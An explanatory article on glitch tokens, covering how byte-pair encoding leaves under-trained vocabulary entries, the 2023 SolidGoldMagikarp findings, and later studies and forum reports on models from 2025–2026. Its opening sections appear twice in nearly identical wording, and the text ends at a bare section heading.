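# Glitch tokens: how under-trained vocabulary entries distort interpretability and weaken security

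## What is a glitch token?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally. Usually, the model fails to repeat the token when asked, and instead returns a different word, changes the subject or stalls. Research on glitch tokens dates from early 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed in this way on " SolidGoldMagikarp" and more than a hundred other odd strings. The usual explanation is that developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and some entries almost never appear in the training text, so the model learns almost nothing about them.

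### From text to probabilities

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and a separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer cuts the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the" into five tokens: "The", " cat", " sat", " on" and " the". The space before a word is part of the token, which is why " SolidGoldMagikarp" has one inside its quotation marks. Each token has a number, which is its place in the vocabulary, the fixed list of all tokens the model can read or write. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

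The model uses each token's number to look up a vector, the token's input embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector is a list of 768 values, which start out random and are adjusted during training. From then on, the model works with the vector instead of the string. The number assigned to " cat" doesn't show that the word starts with a c, so the model has to learn everything it can use about a token's spelling or meaning during training. If training barely changed the vector, the model has very little information about the token.

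The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the final position (here, the one for " the") and multiplies it with the unembedding matrix, also known as the LM head, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product of a token's row u and the hidden state h is a raw score, the token's logit:

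zᵢ = uᵢ · h

A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary held only " mat", " floor" and " sofa", with logits of 5, 4 and 3, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

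A token has an input embedding, which represents it when it appears in the input, and an unembedding row, which is used to compute its logit as a possible output. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for both, which is called tying the embeddings. Repeating a token depends on both steps, because the input embedding must carry enough information to identify the token and the unembedding row must then give it the highest logit. A failed repetition test does not show which step failed. Researchers also use the unembedding matrix to interpret hidden states (the "logit lens"), so an odd row can distort those interpretations too.

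### The 2023 discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while developing a tool for interpreting language models. The tool was meant to find the prompt most likely to produce a chosen output. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers when they adjust a random picture to maximize the probability the classifier assigns to a label such as "goldfish". A token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted the input embeddings instead and kept the results close to the embeddings of real tokens.

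This got them interested in how the embeddings are arranged. They sorted the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around a set of centre points, and for each group looked up the real token nearest the centre to see whether it fitted the group's theme. The same few strings came up run after run: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and some control characters. Often, the string nearest a group's centre did not belong to that group. Many of these strings lay unusually close to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

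Web searches turned up nothing substantial about the names, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and ran them on davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, at temperature 0. Some of what came back:

| String to repeat | Output | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" | unrelated word |
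| "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" | a different odd token |
| " strutConnector" | "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" | spelling out something else |
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." | insult |
| "StreamerBot", run again | "I don't know what you're talking about" | evasion |
| " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." | hard to classify |

The two results for "StreamerBot" should not both occur at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed, but did not test, that several logits were almost equal and rounding errors determined which was highest.

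Next they tested the whole vocabulary with the repetition request. Simple pattern matching cleared all but a few thousand tokens. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and found 374 that it could not repeat properly. They labelled about 241 of these "merely confused". These are mostly fragments of familiar words that rarely stand alone, and ChatGPT completed them, repeating "ysics" as "physics" and "bsite" as "website". They labelled the other 133 or so "truly weird", and the term "glitch token" now mainly refers to these. The boundary between the two groups was never sharp, and ChatGPT's responses changed over time. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", a couple of weeks later as "406", and after that it stalled at the opening quotation mark. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the GPT-3 models still misbehaved.

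Many glitch tokens look like leftover text from web pages, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" from the inner workings of an online shop, " RandomRedditorWithNo" from the forum site Reddit, and "SpaceEngineers" from the logs of an online game. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the text used to build the vocabulary contained a lot of this material, while the more carefully selected text used to train the models contained very little. This explanation of how such entries arise has held up well, but it does not explain why one string produces an insult and another produces a mention of a banana.

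### Training history, vector and behaviour

The 2023 story conflates three properties of a token: rarity in training, an abnormal vector, and abnormal model behaviour. None of them guarantees the others. "Glitch token" describes behaviour, and LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), a short entry on the forum that hosted the discovery, defines it by anomalous output alone. An "under-trained token" is one that appeared so seldom in training that its vectors were barely learned. People may use one property as a stand-in for another because some are easier to check. Usually only the developer can count how often a token appeared in training, whereas anyone with the model's weights can inspect the vectors and anyone with access to the model can test its behaviour.

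A token's embedding vector is an unreliable guide to how rare the token was in training. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every input embedding in GPT-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. About 936 tokens had very short vectors. Nearly all were reserved entries and unusual bytes, and Finke infers that they probably never occurred in training. But some Chinese phrases from spam and adult websites, which one would also expect to be rare, had unusually long vectors, as did some very common English tokens and tokens typical of code. These long vectors were also far from the average embedding, whereas those of the glitch tokens reported in 2023 were close to it.

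Rare tokens don't always cause failures. Finke asked GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary as GPT-oss, about the token "毛片免费观看", a phrase advertising free pornographic videos. GPT-5 correctly identified the text as Chinese and related to watching something, and it could list some of the characters. Finke concludes that the token appeared in training at least once, and presumably only a few times. When Finke tested several models on the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors, the OpenAI models recognised some and missed many others, while Anthropic's Claude 4 got all of them right. Anthropic has its own vocabulary, so Claude would receive the same characters as different tokens. This is decent evidence that the failures come from the tokens rather than the text.

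Finally, abnormal behaviour does not prove that a token was rare. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with public weights on every token in their vocabularies. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it, and count its characters, and a token that failed any of these tasks counted as a glitch token. The glitch rate, the share of the vocabulary that failed, ranged from 11.86% to 19.50% across the models. I would not read these high rates as the share of tokens that are under-trained.

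## What is a glitch token?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally. The usual sign is that the model fails to repeat a string when asked, and instead returns a different word, changes the subject or stalls. The subject dates from early 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models failed in this way on " SolidGoldMagikarp" and more than a hundred other odd strings. The usual explanation is that developers set the vocabulary before they train the model, and some entries then rarely appear in the training text, so the model learns almost nothing about them.

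### From text to probabilities

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "The cat sat on the" into five: "The", " cat", " sat", " on" and " the". The space before a word belongs to the token, which is why " SolidGoldMagikarp" has one inside its quotation marks. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens the model can read or write, and each token is numbered by its place in that list. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

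The model uses each token's number to look up a vector, called the token's input embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector is a list of 768 values that start out random and are adjusted during training. From then on, the model works with the vector instead of the string. The number for " cat" doesn't show that the word starts with a c, so the model has to learn whatever it knows about a token's spelling or meaning from training. If training barely changed a token's vector, the model has very little information about that token.

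The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the final position (here, the one for " the") and multiplies it with the unembedding matrix, or LM head, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product of a token's row u and the hidden state h is a raw score, the token's logit:

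zᵢ = uᵢ · h

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only " mat", " floor" and " sofa", with logits of 5, 4 and 3. Their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

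Each token has an input embedding, which the model uses to read it, and an unembedding row, which the model uses to write it. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for both, a design called tied embeddings. Repeating a token depends on both its input embedding and its unembedding row. The input embedding must carry enough information to identify the token, and the unembedding row must produce the highest logit. A failed repetition does not show which of the two caused the failure. Researchers also use the unembedding matrix to interpret hidden states (the "logit lens"), so an unusual row can distort their interpretations too.

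### The 2023 discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins came across broken tokens by accident while developing a tool for interpreting language models, which searched for the prompt most likely to produce a chosen output. Researchers who study image classifiers do something similar when they adjust a random picture to maximize the probability that the classifier assigns to "goldfish". This is harder with text because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted the input embeddings instead, and kept the results close to the embeddings of real tokens.

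This got them interested in how the embeddings were arranged. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that clusters vectors around a set of centre points, and looked up the real token nearest each centre to see whether it fitted the group's theme. The same few strings came up in run after run: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and some control characters. Often the string did not belong to the group whose centre it was nearest to. Many of these strings had embeddings unusually close to the average for the whole vocabulary.

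Web searches turned up nothing substantial about the names, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and ran them at temperature 0 on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Some of what came back:

| String to repeat | Output | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
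| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" | unrelated word |
| "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" | a different odd token |
| " strutConnector" | "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" | spelling out something else |
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." | insult |
| "StreamerBot", run again | "I don't know what you're talking about" | evasion |
| " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." | hard to classify |

The two results for "StreamerBot" should not both occur at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several logits were almost equal and that rounding errors determined which was largest.

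Next they ran the whole vocabulary through the repetition request. Simple pattern matching ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and found 374 that it could not repeat properly. They labelled 241 of these "merely confused". These are often fragments of familiar words that rarely stand alone, and ChatGPT completed them, returning "physics" for "ysics" and "website" for "bsite". They labelled the other 133 or so "truly weird". The boundary between the two groups was not sharp, and ChatGPT's responses changed over time. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then a couple of weeks later as "406", and after that it stalled at the opening quotation mark. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the GPT-3 models still misbehaved.

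Many glitch tokens look like leftover text from web pages: "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" from the inner workings of an online shop, " RandomRedditorWithNo" from the forum site Reddit, and "SpaceEngineers" from something to do with online games. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that OpenAI built the vocabulary from text with a lot of this material in it, then trained the models on more carefully selected text that contained very little of it. This explains why such entries exist, but not why a model responds to one string with an insult and to another by mentioning a banana.

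### Training history, vector and behaviour

The 2023 story conflates three properties of a token: being rare in training, having an abnormal vector, and making the model behave abnormally. None of these guarantees the others. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), a short entry on the forum that hosted the discovery, defines a "glitch token" by anomalous output alone. An "under-trained token" is one that appeared so seldom in training that its vectors were barely shaped by it. It is tempting to use one property as a stand-in for another because some are easier to check. Usually only the developer can count how often a token appeared in training, but anyone with the model's weights can inspect the vectors, and anyone with access to the model can test its behaviour.

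A token's embedding vector is an unreliable guide to how rare the token was in training. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every input embedding in GPT-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights. About 936 tokens had very short vectors. Nearly all were reserved entries and unusual bytes, and Finke infers that they probably never occurred in training. However, some Chinese phrases from spam and adult websites had unusually long vectors, although one would expect them to be rare too. Some very common English tokens and tokens typical of code also had unusually long vectors. The long vectors lay far from the average embedding, whereas those of the glitch tokens reported in 2023 lay close to it.

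Rare tokens do not always cause failures. Finke asked GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary as GPT-oss, about the token "毛片免费观看", a phrase advertising free pornographic videos. GPT-5 correctly answered that the text was Chinese and had to do with watching something, and it could list some of the characters. Finke concludes that the token appeared in training at least once, and presumably only a few times. Finke then tested several models on the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors. The OpenAI models recognised some and missed many others, while Anthropic's Claude 4 got all of them right. Anthropic has its own vocabulary, so Claude would receive the same characters as different tokens. The difference in results is therefore decent evidence that the tokens cause the failures, not the text.

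Abnormal behaviour does not prove that a token was rare in the training data. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with public weights on three tasks for every token in their vocabularies: repeat the token, spell it, and count its characters. A token that failed any of the three counted as a glitch token. The glitch rate, the share of the vocabulary that failed, ranged from 11.86% to 19.50%. These figures are not counts of under-trained tokens, because between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens, depending on the model or definition, failed only the character count, which models can also get wrong for ordinary words. Results also vary between models with the same vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on 15,878, although Meta gave both the same vocabulary. If the two were trained on similar text, rarity cannot explain the difference.

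### Reports on models of 2025 and 2026

Glitch tokens still occur in models released after 2023. The broadest evidence is the survey by Tang and colleagues, which includes recent models. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, failed on 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens, and most of those failures involved repetition or spelling. For models whose weights are secret, the evidence consists of single cases of widely varying quality.

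The clearest example involves GPT-5. When Finke asked it to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The task is about as simple as possible and the answer is plainly wrong, but it is close in meaning. This suggests the model had learned roughly what the token means without learning to reproduce it, though one example is not enough to establish this.

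Tang and colleagues cite this case and two reports on newer models. The report on Claude Opus 5 is Hruss (2026), *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. Hruss typed "see the below" followed by a dash, and Claude replied with text that looked like other people's prompts. Every word in that trigger is common. Hruss thinks the model treated the prompt as unfinished and kept writing it, as a base model (one not yet trained to be a chat assistant) would.

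The Opus 5 case is weak evidence for a glitch token, and tests on a personal blog count against it. Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026) reports 1,369 calls to the model. Replies to the message "##" averaged 1,849 tokens, and many were whole essays or stories. Replies to "---" averaged 1,326 tokens, while "--" got a short, sensible note that the message looked empty. Both "##" and "---" are standard marks in Markdown, a way of formatting plain text, so they must be very common in training data. The model also read its input correctly. When a file header broke off at the word "post", it continued with "_id" and "_title", as if to complete "post_id" and "post_title". Context mattered too. With no standing instructions, 7 to 10 of every 12 replies to "---" were documents, but none of 24 were when one line explained that a user was chatting through a messaging interface.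 These results suggest confusion about where the user's turn ends. Luke Nicholls, in *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), adds that Anthropic had made no public comment and that the trigger became unreliable from 2 August.

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report from OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". A loop alone does not show that a particular vocabulary entry is at fault, because models also get stuck on ordinary words. In one of the Opus 5 runs on Austin's Nerdy Things, the model drafted a good answer, then printed "Done." on 27 separate lines before giving it. Evidence for a glitch token would include a string that triggers the loop and similar text that does not. Tang and colleagues give neither, so the bug report is weak evidence of a glitch token.

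Other reports from the same forum fit better. In early 2026, Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* described how OpenAI's coding agent kept writing Chinese gambling phrases into its messages and code. Another user in the thread posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex finished a message in Japanese and then printed a botched call to an external tool, with a variant of "天天中彩票" ("win the lottery every day") in the middle. That user saw the problem only in long conversations. A third user reported that GPT-5.2-Chat printed a string of such phrases in place of a tool call, then repeated the tool's name until the user restarted the server. Finke had already listed a close variant of the lottery phrase as a single entry in the vocabulary OpenAI has used since GPT-4o.

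In these failures, the models wrote the odd strings unprompted, whereas the 2023 failures occurred when users asked models to read such strings. The models also seem to have trouble reading these strings, since a user in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* found that ChatGPT could not translate the Chinese text afterwards.

By mid-August similar phrases were appearing at the end of the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Ifanr (爱范儿), proposes a two-part mechanism. The model that writes the titles sometimes fails to stop when the title is complete and has to write more. It then tends to pick vocabulary entries it never learned to use, many of which, in Chinese, are spam. The second part has some support, as Ifanr reports that ChatGPT gives irrelevant answers when asked to repeat certain spam phrases that are single tokens. But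 the stray text was not always spam. One title about a comic ran on into the Kannada word for "picture" and then into what looks like the model's own reasoning about how long the title should be. Another, about educational qualifications, ended with an Armenian word stem meaning "level". These two foreign words look more like sensible associations in the wrong language. And if the model is failing to stop, some other fault may be the cause, and the under-trained tokens may only affect what it writes next. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July 2026 and said they expected future model updates to fix it, but did not give a cause.

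## How do nearly unused entries get into a vocabulary?

Developers create most vocabulary entries by running a program that finds common strings in a sample of text. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) for this. BPE adds a string as a token because it is frequent in the sample at that point. The token may become rare once BPE builds longer tokens from it, or the string may be rare in the text on which the developer later trains the model. Either way, the entry stays in the vocabulary because standard BPE never removes entries.

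### Byte-pair encoding on nine words

BPE starts from the smallest units, which are single bytes in many current tokenizers and letters in this example. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in the sample, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Merges normally stay within a word.

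For example, a sample of nine words might contain "cup" four times, "cut" three times and "up" twice. The vocabulary starts with the letters c, u, p and t, and the developer wants seven entries, which leaves room for three merges. The pair c + u occurs seven times, u + p six times and u + t three times, so BPE merges c and u first.

| Merge | Pair and count | Sample after the merge | Uses of "cu" alone |
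| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c + u, 7 | cu·p ×4, cu·t ×3, u·p ×2 | 7 |
| 2 | cu + p, 4 | cup ×4, cu·t ×3, u·p ×2 | 3 |
| 3 | cu + t, 3 | cup ×4, cut ×3, u·p ×2 | 0 |

BPE created "cu" because it was the most frequent pair in the sample. After two more merges, the tokenizer no longer produces "cu" for any of the nine words. A model trained on this text would process the tokens "cup" and "cut" many times but never "cu".

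To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into the smallest units and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The misspelling "cuup" becomes "cu", "u" and "p", because neither of the later merges applies. A typo can therefore make the tokenizer output an entry that it never outputs for clean text.

### Fragments left over from merges

Real vocabularies contain many entries like "cu". The glitch token " TheNitromeFan" is a username, and BPE had to build " TheNitrome" before it could build the full name. In GPT-2's vocabulary the fragment is number 42,089 and the full name is number 42,090, so BPE extended the fragment at the next merge. This suggests that "Fan" followed it almost every time. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the vocabularies of more than twenty models for under-trained tokens, and they list " TheNitrome" among those in GPT-2.

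A fragment often has to be in the vocabulary because a longer token is built from it. Tang and colleagues found that "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, while "Infrastructure" works normally. When they deleted the merge that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed their tests on the whole word.

*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) describes these entries as intermediate steps toward more common tokens. It reports that Bostrom and Durrett noticed a "dead zone" of such entries in 2020, and that the zone was larger in BPE vocabularies than in those built by UnigramLM, a rival method that starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it.

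The best recent count is by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*. For each token they computed

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often the finished tokenizer produces the token in a large body of English web text, and F₂ is how often it produces longer tokens built from it. In the nine-word example, "cu" has R = 0/(0 + 7) = 0 and "cup" has R = 4/(4 + 0) = 1. A low R alone would also catch useful prefixes such as "re", so they added a second condition: the token's neighbours on at least one side must be fairly predictable. Only a few endings can follow " includ", whereas hundreds can follow "re".

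By this measure, leftovers make up 4.07% of the Latin-script entries in BLOOM's vocabulary, 5.07% in Qwen's, 6.48% in DeepSeek-V3's, 8.02% in the one OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, 8.12% in Llama 3's and 10.36% in Gemma 3's. Sun and colleagues counted only Latin-script entries but saw the same pattern in other scripts. For example, Qwen's vocabulary has an entry for the Chinese idiom "莫名其妙" ("confusing"), and the entry just before it is the idiom's first three characters, which mean nothing by themselves.

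These percentages don't measure the share of tokens that are under-trained. R is a ratio, so a fragment of a very common word can have a low R and still occur often enough for the model to learn it. English web text also gives little evidence about fragments that occur mainly in code. The cut-off for R was much stricter for the OpenAI, Llama and Gemma vocabularies than for the other three, so the six percentages can't be ranked reliably.

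Such fragments seem to do modest harm in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues altered 10,000 quiz questions so that each contained a fragment, for example by adding punctuation that makes the tokenizer split ".assembly" into ".as" and "sembly". Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points. When they barred the fragments, so that the tokenizer split the same altered text into other pieces, the score fell by 0.82 points. The fragments therefore account for roughly half of the loss, and the odd spelling presumably accounts for the rest.

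### One document can be enough

BPE counts every occurrence of a pair, even if all the occurrences come from one document. The clearest cases are in StarCoder2, a family of code models whose developers published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several very long tokens to a single document that illustrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" without spaces. One source file with solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the German of eastern Switzerland. A document full of encoded binary data produced "BjKPZFq".

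*From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) analyzes the placeholder token. The token misspells "ipsum" as "ipum", so it would be useless even for another project that used the same placeholder. Its pieces are also in the vocabulary, and many of them are under-trained. In this way, one repetitive document can add a series of entries to the vocabulary.

They also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating this cause. They collected 14.4 million code files, built a BPE vocabulary of 32,768 entries from a random 0.25% of them, and trained a small language model on the collection. The model failed to repeat 640 of the 646 tokens that looked least trained. They then changed the merge rule to favour pairs found in many repositories and programming languages, and trained the same kind of model again. The new model failed on 44 of 646. The model's small size can't explain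 the difference, since it was the same in both runs.

Some one-source tokens, such as "FHIR" and "PHPFHIR", which occur in only one PHP project, were among the first 5,000 merges. Still, late merges seem especially likely to produce nearly unused entries, because by then BPE has used up the common strings. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers built from the same corpus that share the first 90% of their entries. One continued with ordinary BPE for the last 10%, and the other switched to tokens that span several words. The model with the ordinary BPE vocabulary had far more entries whose vectors resembled those of tokens absent from its training data.

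### Building the vocabulary from one text and training on another

A string can be common across thousands of documents in the tokenizer's sample and still be rare in the model's training text. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this explanation for the 2023 tokens, and it applies even more when a developer reuses another model's vocabulary. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, though their developers trained them on other data.

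Land and Bartolo tested the 2% or so of each vocabulary that looked least trained, and confirmed a token if the model gave it a probability below 1% when prompted to repeat it. They confirmed 67 of 999 candidates in the largest GPT-2, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but did not meet this fairly strict criterion in GPT-2.

The mismatch can also come from how developers clean the text. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line break appears untrained, including the tab, which is common in ordinary files. Yi, a Chinese–English model, has vocabulary entries such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that a faulty script mangled the line breaks in the tokenizer's sample and left a stray "n" at the start of the next word.

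The research group EleutherAI built a new tokenizer for its open model GPT-NeoX 20B from the Pile, a collection of over 825 GiB of text, and then trained the model on the same collection (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later used this tokenizer for OLMo 1.7 but trained that model on its own collection, Dolma 1.7.

| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Training data | Confirmed / tested |
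| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | the Pile | the Pile | 10 / 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | the Pile | the Pile | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | the Pile | Dolma 1.7 | 178 / 993 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's tokenizer | the Pile | 200 / 999 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same entries, so merge fragments and one-document tokens can't by themselves explain the difference between 10 and 178. Something about how the models were trained must explain it. One of the tokens that failed in OLMo is "medscimonit", which looks like the abbreviated title of the journal *Medical Science Monitor*. This string probably became an entry because the Pile includes a great deal of medical literature.

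GPT-J was trained on the same data as GPT-NeoX but uses GPT-2's vocabulary, and 200 of its candidates failed. The GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX vocabularies are the same size and were both built with BPE, yet Black and colleagues found that they share only 36,938 of 50,257 entries. Many of GPT-2's longest tokens look like junk text from over-represented websites, while most of GPT-NeoX's longest are scientific terms such as "immunohistochemistry". Neither vocabulary is bad in itself, but each does badly when a model trains on different data from the data used to build the vocabulary.

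There are several differences between GPT-NeoX and OLMo that the comparison does not control for:

- **Model size.** This can matter a lot. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B and only 800 in Gemma 7B, which share a vocabulary. But Pythia 6.7B is about as large as OLMo and had only 14, so size is unlikely to be the main reason here.
- **Amount of training.** GPT-NeoX trained on about 470 billion tokens and OLMo on about 2 trillion. More text should give rare entries more chances to appear, so this difference probably makes the gap look smaller than it would otherwise be.
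- **Repetition in the data.** Black and colleagues used the Pile with its duplicates. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) reports filters that removed 48% of the tokens in the collection's main web crawl because they were too repetitive. Repetition is what gets odd strings into a vocabulary in the first place, so the cleaning may matter as much as the choice of sources.
- **Weight decay.** This is a routine step that shrinks a model's weights slightly during training. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia it skipped the input embeddings of tokens absent from the current batch, whereas in OLMo 1.7 it applied to all of them and pushed those of unseen tokens almost to zero. OLMo might therefore fail on some tokens that GPT-NeoX could still repeat after equally little practice.
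- **Tokenizer software.** A change in the library that runs the tokenizer altered how it handles some combinations of spaces and line breaks. Land and Bartolo left the unreachable tokens out of the test, but the change may have affected others.

Weight decay is probably the most serious of these, because it could change the count even if the training data were identical. But Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data, and Land and Bartolo knew how often each token occurred in it. The tokens with the most suspicious vectors were the rarest. Together with the GPT-J result, this makes mismatched data the most likely main cause of the gap, though the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from new sources and how much from cleaning.

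Matching the tokenizer's training data to the model's does not remove the problem entirely. The tokens that still fail in GPT-NeoX include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are clearly pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". The vocabulary with 640 failures came from a very small sample of the collection that supplied its model's training text.

### Inherited and extended vocabularies

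Many developers start from an existing vocabulary and add to it, so they keep its unused entries and acquire new ones. Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3 both extend the 100,000-entry vocabulary that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They inherited " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL" from it. If a space comes before the dollar sign, the tokenizer splits "$PostalCodesNL" differently instead of treating it as a single token, which probably made an already rare token even rarer.

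Qwen's developers extended the vocabulary to more than 150,000 entries, adding archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but absent from normal text. Meta added 28,000 entries for Llama 3, including "krvldkf". Land and Bartolo tested candidate entries in both model families and confirmed that 2,450 of 2,966 were under-trained in Qwen1.5 32B, and 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B.

The usual way of extending a vocabulary can also add unused entries. A developer trains a second tokenizer on, say, Estonian text and appends the entries the first one lacks. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, explain why some of these can never appear in the extended tokenizer's output. Suppose the old tokenizer splits "information" into "inform" and "ation", and the developer adds "infor" and "mation". The tokenizer applies its old merges first, so it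 has already built "inform" and "ation" when it reaches the new merges, and the new entries go unused.

Purason and colleagues looked for such entries by passing each token's own string through the tokenizer. If merging doesn't turn that string back into the single token, the token is unreachable, because merging can't produce it from a longer text either. They tested vocabulary extensions for 70 languages. On average, 4.5% of the new entries in Llama 3's vocabulary were unreachable when they added 1,000, and 10.2% when they added 32,000. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 4.3% and 10.5%.

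These are experimental extensions, so they don't describe the entries that Meta and Alibaba added themselves. The test can also be too strict, because Llama 3's tokenizer skips merging when a whole word matches an entry and can therefore produce some entries that merging never would.

### Unreachable entries, stray bytes and reserved tokens

Entries that developers add by hand can conflict with the ones BPE learned. Cohere added more than 1,400 emojis to the vocabulary of its Command R models. Land and Bartolo, who work at Cohere, found that the tokenizer never produced these entries and that their vectors showed no sign of training. Similarly, the tokenizer for Google's Gemma broke up HTML tags before it could match them to their entries. Google released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

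Other unused entries come from UTF-8, the standard text encoding, which represents each character as one to four bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, but valid UTF-8 uses only 243 of them, so a vocabulary with an entry for every byte has 13 that valid text never produces. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have byte entries that duplicate their character entries for ordinary letters and digits. These duplicates go unused because the tokenizer always uses the character entry.

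Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so BPE needs two merges to assemble one. The first merge can leave behind a two-byte entry that isn't a character, just as merging letters leaves behind "cu". In Command R, several of these partial characters are pieces of the English flag emoji. Land and Bartolo traced them to an open-source program that converted pictures of flags into emojis when processing Wikipedia pages.

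StarCoder2 has the opposite problem of a missing entry. Its vocabulary lacks one byte that valid text can contain, so the tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

Finally, developers reserve entries for later use, such as numbered placeholders that let them add functions without changing the tokenizer. AI21's Jamba model has 1,542 untrained special tokens, and its only trained one marks the start of a text. However, Land and Bartolo found that reserved markers that should never have occurred in training, such as the one for a hidden word, often had. This is probably because code and tutorials about language models spell these markers out as ordinary text, which some tokenizers convert into the real special tokens.

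## What does training do to the vector of a token it rarely sees?

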